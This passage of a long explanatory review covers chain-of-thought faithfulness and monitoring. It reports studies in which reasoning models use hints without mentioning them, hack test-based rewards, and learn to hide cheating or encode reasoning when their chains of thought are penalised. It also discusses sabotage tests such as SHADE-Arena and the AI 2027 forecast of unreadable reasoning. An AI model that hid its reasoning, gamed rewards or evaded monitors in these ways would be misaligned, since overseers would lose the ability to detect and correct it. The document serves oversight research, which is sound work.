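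Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Five of these were a user's stated preference for an answer, an earlier reply in which the model had chosen it, and a visual mark, made-up metadata or leaked grading code that pointed to it. The sixth was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's account of the results in *Lie to Me* (2026).

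In Anthropic's paper, more reinforcement learning on results made the models a little more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they learned to exploit it but usually mentioned it in under 2% of cases. Unfaithful chains of thought were also longer than faithful ones, so lack of room doesn't explain the omissions.

The prompts in all these tests were arguably unnatural. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithfulness without planting anything in the prompt. It used pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where giving the same answer to both means getting one wrong. A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be responding to something it doesn't mention. The paper classed 16.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's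 pairs as unfaithful, 7.0% of ChatGPT-4o's and 5.3% of DeepSeek-R1's. These rates are much lower than the omission rates in the hint tests, but they come from ordinary questions.

Explanations that leave out real reasons were a problem for the many researchers who treated the CoT as an account of how a model works, even if they were not a problem for people who monitor coding agents. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built CoT into a model or dataset also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

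### How a faithfulness rate is computed

In March 2026, Young extended Anthropic's test to twelve reasoning models with public weights. The models came from nine developers and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option for a given question. A hint counted as influencing the model if the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the CoT depended on the hint and acknowledged it.

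One of the six hints only rearranged the options, which leaves no text to acknowledge, so the main rate covers the other five. That makes 498 × 5 × 12 = 29,880 runs with a hint. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of them, or 34%. Sonnet judged that the CoT acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those. The faithfulness rate is

7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%.

In the other 3,115 cases, a hint apparently changed the answer and the CoT left this out. These cases make up 30% of the influenced runs and about 10% of all runs with a hint. The 30% figure is more useful for judging how honest the explanations of influenced answers are, and the 10% figure for estimating how often someone reading all the output would come across a concealed influence.

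The average also combines hints with very different acknowledgement rates. The models acknowledged a hint that claimed unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, one about the grading system 77.7%, an opinion from a Stanford professor 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5%. The unauthorised-access hint influenced answers so often that it supplied nearly a third of the influenced cases. If each of the five hints counted equally, the overall rate would be 63%. Rates differed as much between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were almost unrelated to model size.

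The rate depends on the judging method. Young also used a method that first searched the CoT for key words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% when Sonnet judged. The word search counted any mention of the professor's view, while Sonnet had to decide whether the model relied on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young writes that the ranking of the models is stable across the two.

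The rate leaves out the 19,604 runs in which the model did not switch to the hinted answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025) examined such cases, which made up 67% to 76% of its sample, and found that many models didn't mention the hint there either. That result is hard to interpret. The hint may have made a model more confident, or delayed it, without changing the answer. But if the model ignored the hint, an explanation that doesn't mention it leaves out no real reason.

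A model can also switch to the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint, which can make the measured faithfulness rate too low. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 198 hardest GPQA questions. The model got 52 wrong on a first attempt, and got 16 of those right on a second attempt with no hint. Suppose that a hint to the correct answer had raised this to 40, and that 12 of those 40 CoTs mentioned the hint. The faithfulness rate would then be 12 out of 40, or 30%. But if 16 of the 40 would have been right anyway, only 24 were due to the hint, and the rate is 12 out of 24, or 50%. Anthropic's paper corrects for random switching by assuming that it is spread evenly over the options, but a model that has ruled out two options will guess between the rest. Young's rule has no such correction. Hints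 to a wrong answer should be less affected, because second attempts tend towards the right one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. A transformer computes in many parts at once, while a CoT is a single sequence of sentences, so it has to leave things out. Other measures rated many of the CoTs flagged by the hint test as faithful, including more than half of them for some models. Models were also much more likely to mention the hint when they had a larger computing budget for answering. This seems a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it offers little help to someone who wants to know whether a professor's name decided a model's answer to a medical question.

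Young also compared the CoT with the final answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the CoTs mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a keyword count can't establish that, because the answers may leave out the hint just to keep things short for the user. Still, a monitor that can read only the final answers would miss most mentions of the hint.

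Later in 2026, researchers repeated Anthropic's test on thirty models. Anthropic had said in reports on its newer models that such tests no longer worked because the models no longer used the hints. The researchers found that these models still used them, though less often than older models and less often when the hint was wrong. All thirty models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. OpenAI's newest models at the time, the GPT-5.6 series, followed wrong hints fairly often and seldom mentioned them, but OpenAI releases only a summary of their CoT, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

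An automated system carried out most of that study, and it could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. The choice of judge model probably explains part of the discrepancy. An older judge gave a result close to Anthropic's 39%, while a newer one rated the same CoTs as far more faithful. Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but with more explicit hints and a different judge, so the difference between 39% and 74.8% is not good evidence of progress between 2025 and 2026.

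### Justifying an answer and computing it

All the hints described so far are easy enough for a model to use without writing anything. For example, it can see that a professor favours option C and choose C. In July 2025 Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished between CoT as rationalisation, which justifies an answer the model could have reached without it, and CoT as computation, which the model needs in order to reach the answer. According to Li and colleagues' summary, they argued that monitorability, rather than faithfulness, is the key property for monitoring a system while it runs.

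The distinction between rationalisation and computation explains why the results above look so bad. A model can omit a rationalisation, shorten it or replace it with a better-sounding one without performing worse, but if it leaves out a necessary computation, it gets the wrong answer. The computation might not be legible, but some trace of it has to be in the CoT for a monitor to find. A single CoT can also serve as both computation and rationalisation, so it may include a long, necessary calculation but omit the one-line reason the model chose to do it.

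METR tested the idea in August 2025 by making the hints harder. It first repeated an earlier Anthropic hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got matching results. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with competition-level maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that guessing would rarely work, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all of ten attempts. If the model then solved one with a hint in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the hint.

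METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue states the answer. A harder one might be a programmer's note that gives the answer as the number of characters in a phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR estimated the probability that the model would work out the answer if it had to reply immediately. METR classed clues at 99% or more as trivial and clues at 1% or less as requiring a chain of thought (CoT). The three kinds of hint that METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

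METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. Under the strict one, the CoT has to acknowledge that the model is using a clue. Under the relaxed one, it only has to show every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model might write that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2. After continuing with the original problem for a while, it might wonder what 16 plus 7 is and answer 23. This CoT fails the strict test because it invents a dream instead of acknowledging the clue, but it passes the relaxed test because it shows the calculation.

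The models weren't reliably faithful by the strict definition, even on complex clues. METR found only three plausible failures by the relaxed definition in 21,272 runs with clues that required a CoT, and it wasn't certain about those three. People who cite this result as proof that difficult reasoning is faithful should add that it applies to the relaxed definition, under which the models could still misdescribe what they were doing.

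That may be enough for a monitor. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the maths problem, the CoT and the answer, but not the clue or the prompt, and asked whether the solution was genuine. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial. A model that can't solve a problem has no real derivation to write, and a reader can probably notice that it's missing without knowing about the clue.

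A false-alarm rate of 3.8% would be a burden in practice. If 1,000 of a million runs involved cheating, a monitor with METR's error rates would catch 993 of them and raise about 38,000 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. METR notes that its monitor was rudimentary and that the error rates may not be good enough for every use.

The experiment also made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. The runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, while the other runs used problems it could, so a monitor might have picked up on the difference in difficulty. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR had to instruct them forcefully to use them, which could have made them mention the clues more often. Professional prompt writers then spent 119 hours trying to get the models to conceal their use of clues. Their prompts lowered faithfulness on easy clues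 but did not get past the monitor, and on hard clues relaxed faithfulness stayed high. METR cautions that this doesn't show the models are incapable of hiding their reasoning, since training might bring out abilities that prompts don't.

Google DeepMind's parallel work reached similar conclusions, according to METR, and did include attempts to produce unfaithfulness through reinforcement learning. However, it used ordinary models told to reason in their visible output, which developers train to please readers. They may not train a CoT that way.

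### What the omissions mean for forecasts

Forecasts that depend on the CoT being a full record of a model's reasons were wrong from the start. Chat models left out decisive influences in 2023, and in 2026 even the model that disclosed the most among Young's twelve left out about one in ten. Developers can't rely on the CoT to reveal whether a model marked down a job applicant because of age or sex. METR lists this kind of discrimination, flattery and subtle changes of behaviour under test among the behaviours too simple to need written reasoning.

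Lanham's hope that overseers could block actions whose reasoning they disapproved of holds up better, at least for actions that take planning. Most of the evidence from the hint tests doesn't apply when a model has to work out how to exploit a grading program or insert a hidden flaw in someone's code, because the hints could influence a model without it having to work anything out. OpenAI planned to read o1's CoT for signs that it was manipulating a user. Some manipulation, such as telling people what they want to hear, takes no planning, but gaining someone's trust over several weeks in order to exploit it probably does.

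The hint studies are also weak evidence for the forecasts of hidden codes. A model that doesn't mention the professor has left out a reason in ordinary English, which it could keep doing without its language drifting. Lanham and colleagues did test for encoding, by paraphrasing the text or replacing it with dots, and their results were evidence against it in the models of 2023.

METR's results hold only while a model has to write out its reasoning to do the dangerous task, and only while that writing keeps its ordinary meaning, which penalties on the CoT might change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use some clues only by writing out the steps, but a successor may not need to, and the same applies to sabotage. A forecast that monitors will catch difficult misbehaviour should therefore specify how often the model can carry out that misbehaviour with no CoT, much as METR did for its clues, and someone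 will have to measure that rate again for each new model.

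## 2025 to 2026: what happens when the reasoning is penalised

In March 2025 a team at OpenAI published the best-known test of Lanham's warning that training a model on approval of its reasoning could teach it to obscure that reasoning.

### Putting the monitor into the reward

Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a reasoning model on coding tasks. The model learned to exploit flaws in the tests that scored its code. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The model often wrote in its CoT that it was going to cheat, so a monitor that read the CoT could flag it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the CoT "can be far more effective" than watching actions and outputs alone. For example, someone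 who sees only the code may mistake a lookup table for a design choice, even when the model wrote in its CoT that the table is there to beat the tests.

Baker and colleagues tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat. OpenAI reported that penalising thoughts about reward hacking could improve performance in the short run, but it did not get rid of all the misbehaviour and could cause the model to hide its intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

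A made-up example shows how a penalty can help at first and then backfire. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass the tests 20% of the time and cheating always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and the developer subtracts 1 point if the monitor flags the run. Open cheating then earns 0, honest work earns 0.2 on average, and cheating that the CoT never mentions earns 1. At first nearly all the cheating is open, because the model is used to planning in writing, so the penalty pushes it towards honest work. But the model occasionally cheats without saying so, and those runs earn five times the honest average, so training makes them more common.

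More generally, let p be the success rate of honest work, λ the penalty and c the share of unmentioned cheats that the monitor catches. If the monitor never flags honest runs, honesty pays better only when

λc > 1 − p.

With the numbers above, the monitor would have to catch more than 80% of the cheats that the CoT doesn't mention. A monitor that reads only the CoT will catch hardly any of them, and a larger penalty doesn't help when c is close to zero.

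OpenAI advised against applying strong optimisation pressure to the CoTs of leading models. Baker and colleagues called the sacrifice this involves a "monitorability tax". The developer gives up a short-run improvement and accepts a model that sometimes plans in its CoT to cheat, but the monitor keeps working. The developer can still act on what the monitor finds, for instance by repairing the faulty test, which removes the reward for cheating whether or not the model mentions it. Davies and Bearman suggest that a developer may hesitate to accept such disadvantages without some assurance that its competitors will accept them too.

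In the online discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a reader passed on the objection that the cheating was simple enough to do without any reasoning, so the penalised CoT may have served no purpose. If that's right, the penalty deprived the monitor of admissions the model never needed to write, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can hide a dangerous plan it has to work out in writing. Losing those admissions still matters, because developers currently learn a good deal from them.

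Emmons and colleagues gave models increasing help in evading a monitor, and according to Schulz, enough reinforcement learning against the monitor produced complete evasion. Skaf and colleagues, in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), found that penalising the content of a model's reasoning can lead the model to encode it. As the title of a later paper, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), suggests, passing on a hidden message is much easier than carrying out a hidden calculation.

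Anthropic ran a related test without any training and reported it in a risk assessment of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. It took records of reward hacking that its monitoring reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train models against this monitoring. A developer that did would be giving the model something like those repeated attempts, but with many more of them and a reward for each success.

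### Pressure that arrives through the answer

A developer can obey OpenAI's advice to the letter and still change the CoT. The reason is in the arithmetic of reinforcement learning. In a common version, each attempt at a problem gets an advantage A, its reward minus the average for a group of attempts. Training then changes the weights in proportion to

A × Σ ∇ log π(token),

where π is the probability the model gave each token and the sum runs over the whole attempt, CoT included. Say that two of eight attempts earn 1 point and the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the others with a weight of 0.25. It doesn't matter that the score looked only at the answers.

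That is how training teaches a model to reason usefully, but it also reinforces any habit that happens to go with high-scoring answers. If raters dislike flattery, for example, training makes the sentence "I'll tell her the poem is brilliant" rarer in the CoT, because it tends to come before a flattering answer. If the model also produces CoTs that are only about the poem but still lead to praise the raters don't recognise as flattery, training will favour those.

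The second route is spillover through the shared weights. A model trained never to mention a shortcut in its answers may stop mentioning it in its CoT too. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (Drori and colleagues, late 2025) made the general case, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites it for this cause. The title of a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues states that such obfuscation can carry over to unseen tasks. Kokotajlo's split between "mind" and "mask" would block the spillover but not the first route, because training would still change the mind according to the quality of the answer.

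Yan and Hewitt tested a third possibility, in which the reward is flawed but nothing is deliberately penalised. They used three open models and three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on a reward that matched the instructions and another on a flawed reward, with identical prompts. In the first task, the instructions set a word limit, and the flawed reward was given only for exceeding it. In the second, the model had to score two chatbot replies that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward was given for scoring the reply from Google's Gemini above the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the model had to write a correct program, and the flawed reward was given for passing some of ten tests but not all of them.

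A monitor then read the instructions, the prompt and the CoT, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated aim. The monitorability score in the table is the share of flawed-reward runs that the monitor flagged multiplied by the share of correct-reward runs that it did not flag, so a perfect score is 1. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Task | Hacking after correct reward | Hacking after flawed reward | Monitorability score | Score after the remedy |
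|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging replies | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 14% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor caught only 18% of the hacking runs. On the first task, some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the programming task, some CoTs shrank to phrases like "Output code". A more capable monitor raised the scores by 0.12 on average but did not raise them on the task of judging replies, because those CoTs seldom discussed which company's model had written each reply.

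Yan and Hewitt also pasted the CoTs into an untrained copy of the model and let it write the answer. On the word-limit task, these CoTs made the untrained copy exceed the limit about as often as CoTs that openly stated the flawed reward. They did this by listing many topics to cover. So the CoTs helped produce the long answers, but a reader would have taken them for ordinary planning.

The remedy in the last column builds on the same observation, that models reason about what is in their prompts. A language model looks at high- and low-scoring attempts from the first training run and guesses what the reward favours. Developers then repeat the training with that guess included in half of the prompts, and teach the model to produce the resulting CoTs when the guess is absent. The share of hacking runs that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also began to flag correctly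 trained models, particularly on the judging task. The method also rewards a model for describing its reward, so it needs further testing before anyone treats that description as evidence of the model's motive.

These tasks are very different from sabotage. Writing too much and preferring Gemini take no planning, a word count would reveal the first, and a real test suite with gaps doesn't usually require at least one failure. Still, the result weakens an assumption many people made after Baker and colleagues' paper, that a CoT nobody has penalised will describe whatever the model has learned to do.

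### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2026 both companies had said that they tried to keep CoTs out of the reward, and both found that they had failed.

Anthropic reported that in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error had exposed the CoT to the programs that calculate rewards. In some cases these included preference models, which score how good a response looks. The error occurred only in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

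According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier, separate error exposed the CoT in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's CoTs to oversight signals, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

Anthropic's own account of the effects is cautious. It doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, and thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Two of its tests bear on this:

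- When another model paraphrased Mythos Preview's CoT on maths problems, the answers were no worse, which is evidence against a hidden code in that kind of work.
- SHADE-Arena is a test in which a model has to complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Among runs with a long CoT, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8%. Anthropic calls this a "modest but notable" change in the model's ability to control its CoT.

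The 3.8% doesn't isolate the effect of the error, because Mythos Preview was also more capable than its predecessors. If those predecessors included Opus 4.6, the comparison is between two models trained with the same error. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train the model again without the error.

Anthropic mainly defends itself with a different argument. It already considers CoT monitoring generally unreliable for detecting harmful intentions, and makes only the weaker claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the CoT, the model probably isn't using the CoT to reason about it in long sequential steps. Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic relied little on monitorability for its safety case, but still sees the repetition as a sign of inadequate processes. It suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward programs.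 If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has about a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, so errors this rare need an automatic check, such as altering the CoT and seeing whether the reward changes.

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its CoTs out of the reward. But in May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that a new automatic system had found that reward graders received CoTs during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found "no clear reductions in CoT monitorability", though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

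According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, which had seen a draft, OpenAI used the faulty grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI found that graders that could see the CoT agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. The monitorability score also stayed roughly constant over the affected part of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and found no difference in the score, which is much better evidence than Anthropic had. It didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

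The reviewer concluded that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for those measurements to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader had marked it down each time. Since the grader scored 1.5% of attempts, that would be 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might have learned to stop mentioning the wish without its scores on tests of other misbehaviour changing. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

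In that scenario a monitor might still catch the model taking a harmful action, because the model would probably have to reason about the action. But OpenAI would have lost the early warning that the model had such a goal. This seems to me the more serious loss, and an average over a set of tests is unlikely to reveal it.

### Models that nobody has penalised

A fair objection to most of this evidence is that researchers were looking for the effect. They chose tasks where cheating raises the reward, put the monitor's verdict directly into the reward or made the reward contradict the instructions, and often trained until the CoT changed. Schulz calls it an open problem to compare the pressure in such experiments with the pressure in ordinary training. The experiments show that enough pressure can produce the effect, but they provide little evidence about whether ordinary training applies that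 much.

OpenAI's investigation offers some support for the objection. In several of its experiments, training on graded CoTs did not change the property being studied, such as how confident the CoT sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more affected attempts than any of the released models. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties tested, but noted that other properties might change with less training, particularly a habit of mentioning something rare. The total amount of training is also very large. If it were ten trillion tokens and the faulty grader changed its verdict 1% of the time, 1.5 billion tokens would carry the wrong reward. The reviewer suspects that this is more than the training in nearly all the published experiments.

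Large training runs without deliberate penalties have given more direct evidence, and most of it was encouraging up to early 2026. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found little loss of monitorability on average. But on questions with a planted hint, where the model could manage with less reasoning, the CoT got shorter and the monitor did worse. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports another encouraging finding from OpenAI, that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. GPT-6 Astra later broke this pattern, for reasons that remain in dispute.

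It is also hard to find a model that has escaped this pressure, because a company that stops grading CoTs could still pass on the habits that grading taught earlier models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from older models, which had themselves learned from still older ones, and some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Access to the CoT also influenced some of the filters Anthropic used on such data. Redwood Research says that OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs.

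Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, though the accidents aren't the main cause. He suspects spillover, because the models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues, whom Yan and Hewitt cite, found that a CoT can become obfuscated when what earns reward in the CoT conflicts with what earns reward in the output, which helps predict when spillover should matter. There is little conflict when a maths problem has a reliable answer key, and more when a response has to please a rater or pass a test with a loophole.

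Greenblatt also thinks that training against the CoT mostly changes how readily a model writes down reasoning it doesn't need to write down, and does little to improve its ability to do difficult reasoning without writing it down. If he's right, a developer who never penalises the CoT should still expect its models to stop writing down some of their motives, while plans that take pages of working stay visible for longer. A forecast about unpenalised models needs separate probabilities for those outcomes. It also has to specify conditions for the transcripts the model learned from and the quality of its rewards, which developers may get wrong without noticing, as both companies discovered.

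## April to July 2025: a dated forecast of hidden reasoning and a joint warning

Even a developer that never uses the chain of thought (CoT) to compute rewards could lose it by building a model that doesn't need to write one. Two research prototypes made this a practical possibility in the winter of 2024 to 2025. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published a scenario that predicted when it would happen, and in July researchers from several leading developers signed a joint warning that included this risk.

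### Coconut: passing on a vector instead of a word

An ordinary language model ends each forward pass with a vector of activations, which it reduces to a single token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method developed at Meta that skips this reduction. Coconut uses the final vector at one position, instead of a token, as the input at the next. One marker switches the model into this mode and another switches it back to text.

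The model learns this gradually from written solutions. For a three-step solution, it first learns to write all three steps. Two vectors then replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other two steps and the answer. Two more vectors replace the second step, and another two replace the third, leaving six vectors and no written steps. Training scores only the remaining text, so a vector need not mean the same as the sentence it replaced.

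The team tried this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. ProsQA is a logic test the team devised, in which a model must find a path through linked statements about made-up creatures.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written CoT | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same gradual training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
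| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Hao and colleagues emphasise the ProsQA result. They argue that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search many paths before choosing one. In one example, when they switched the model back to text after one vector, it gave its highest probability (0.33) to a creature on one branch. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to a creature on a different branch, which suggests that it had kept both open.

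But pause tokens, which pass no vector back, did almost as well on ProsQA, so the gradual training seems to explain most of the gain on that test. The maths problems are better evidence for the vectors, which scored ten points higher than pause tokens there. The vectors still scored nearly nine points lower than written reasoning, though they used about a third as many tokens.

*Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Coconut replaces readable text with "a giant inscrutable vector", which is a drawback for anyone who relies on reading the CoT. "Inscrutable" is a little strong for the GPT-2 version. When the researchers converted the first vector of a maths problem into tokens, it often matched an intermediate result of the calculation. It is unknown whether this would hold for a large model after long reinforcement learning, and researchers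 were slow to try large models. In February 2026, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* still reproduced Coconut on models with at most 4 billion parameters.

### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, added hidden reasoning in a different place. Their model still writes a token at the end of every run, but it does more work before each one. It has two opening layers P, a block R of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers C. For input x and r repetitions,

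e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, and p = C(sᵣ).

The starting state s₀ is random, and p gives the probabilities for the next token. The block receives e again on every loop. If it didn't, the result would depend only on the starting state, and the process would not settle reliably. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers are equivalent to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The researchers trained the model with a random number of loops, averaging about 32, so that it would work at many depths. To save memory, they calculated the training signal through only the last eight loops. The model had 3.5 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 800 billion tokens using 4,096 processors on the Frontier supercomputer.

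Training the model took three attempts. In the first, looping mixed the tokens together until the model had the same internal state for every token in the text. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third worked after the researchers cut the learning rate and changed how the layers rescale their activations.

On easy science questions, the finished model scored 35% with one loop, 66% with eight and 70% with 32. On GSM8K, under lenient marking, it scored 0% with one loop and 42% with 32. It also wrote out its steps on that test, so looping was helping written reasoning rather than replacing it. OLMo 2, a newer conventional model with twice as many parameters and far more training data, scored 66% on the same test.

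Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that went through the block only once. At the same early stage of training, it scored 2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 10%. This shows that looping gets more out of a given number of parameters, but not that it is a good use of computing power, because the looped model did far more computation per token. Training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

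*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop lengthens the wait for every token. It also increases memory use, because standard software stores a separate set of intermediate results for each loop. Geiping and colleagues had partly solved the memory problem by letting later loops overwrite the stored results of earlier ones. Their model kept only four sets and did no worse on a conversation test. However, looping does not lengthen the text the model has to process, while written steps and Coconut's vectors both do, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes.

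A looped model that starts afresh at each token can do only a limited amount of hidden sequential work before it has to write something. The researchers also tried starting each token from the final state of the previous one, which needed no extra training and saved one or two loops per token. This also removes that limit, because hidden reasoning can then continue from token to token for as long as the model keeps writing.

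### AI 2027's forecast

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They got feedback from more than 100 people and aimed for "predictive accuracy", but stressed that the story was one of many possible futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had earlier proposed separating a model's "mind" from its "mask" to protect its chain of thought.

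In the story, OpenBrain has thousands of AI researchers at work by March 2027, and they make a breakthrough called "neuralese recurrence and memory". The company's new model, Agent-3, passes vectors from its last layers back to its first ones, much as Coconut does. Its long-term memory also consists of vectors instead of written notes, and all the agents working for a person or company can share some of it. OpenBrain's staff can no longer read the model's reasoning. They have to ask it for a translation or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools.

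The main argument for this is about bandwidth. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, choosing one of them conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits,

about as much as a single 16-bit number. The vector that the model had before it chose the token contains thousands of such numbers. Geiping and colleagues' model has 5,280, which at 16 bits each makes 84,480 bits, or about 5,000 times the capacity of a token. *AI 2027* gives a more cautious "over 1,000 times". It compares a model without neuralese to a person with no short-term memory, who has to write down every thought to avoid losing it.

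The arithmetic is right, but it compares capacities, and a model may have no use for most of the extra capacity. The comparison with memory loss is also too bleak, because only information that has to get from later layers back to earlier ones must go through the text. In Coconut, GPT-2 gave worse answers to maths problems with six vectors than with roughly 25 written tokens, although the vectors could hold far more information. This is a small test of how much the extra capacity is worth, and GPT-2 is a poor model for it, but the result suggests that capacity wasn't what limited the model's performance.

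AI 2027 said that, to its authors' knowledge, no leading company had put this into its best models, and guessed that the gain was too small to justify the less efficient training. When a developer trains an ordinary model on the sentence "This is an example", the model can practise predicting every word at once, because the whole sentence is known in advance. If each word also needs a vector from the previous word, the model must process the words one at a time. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway, but reinforcement learning was still a small part of training.

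AI 2027 therefore predicted that "by April 2027" neuralese would look much more worthwhile, because developers would have better techniques and would spend a larger share of training after pretraining. It said its story would go much the same way if developers trained models to think in efficient artificial languages, or if they trained English CoTs to look nice and the models learned to pass each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. It also said the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

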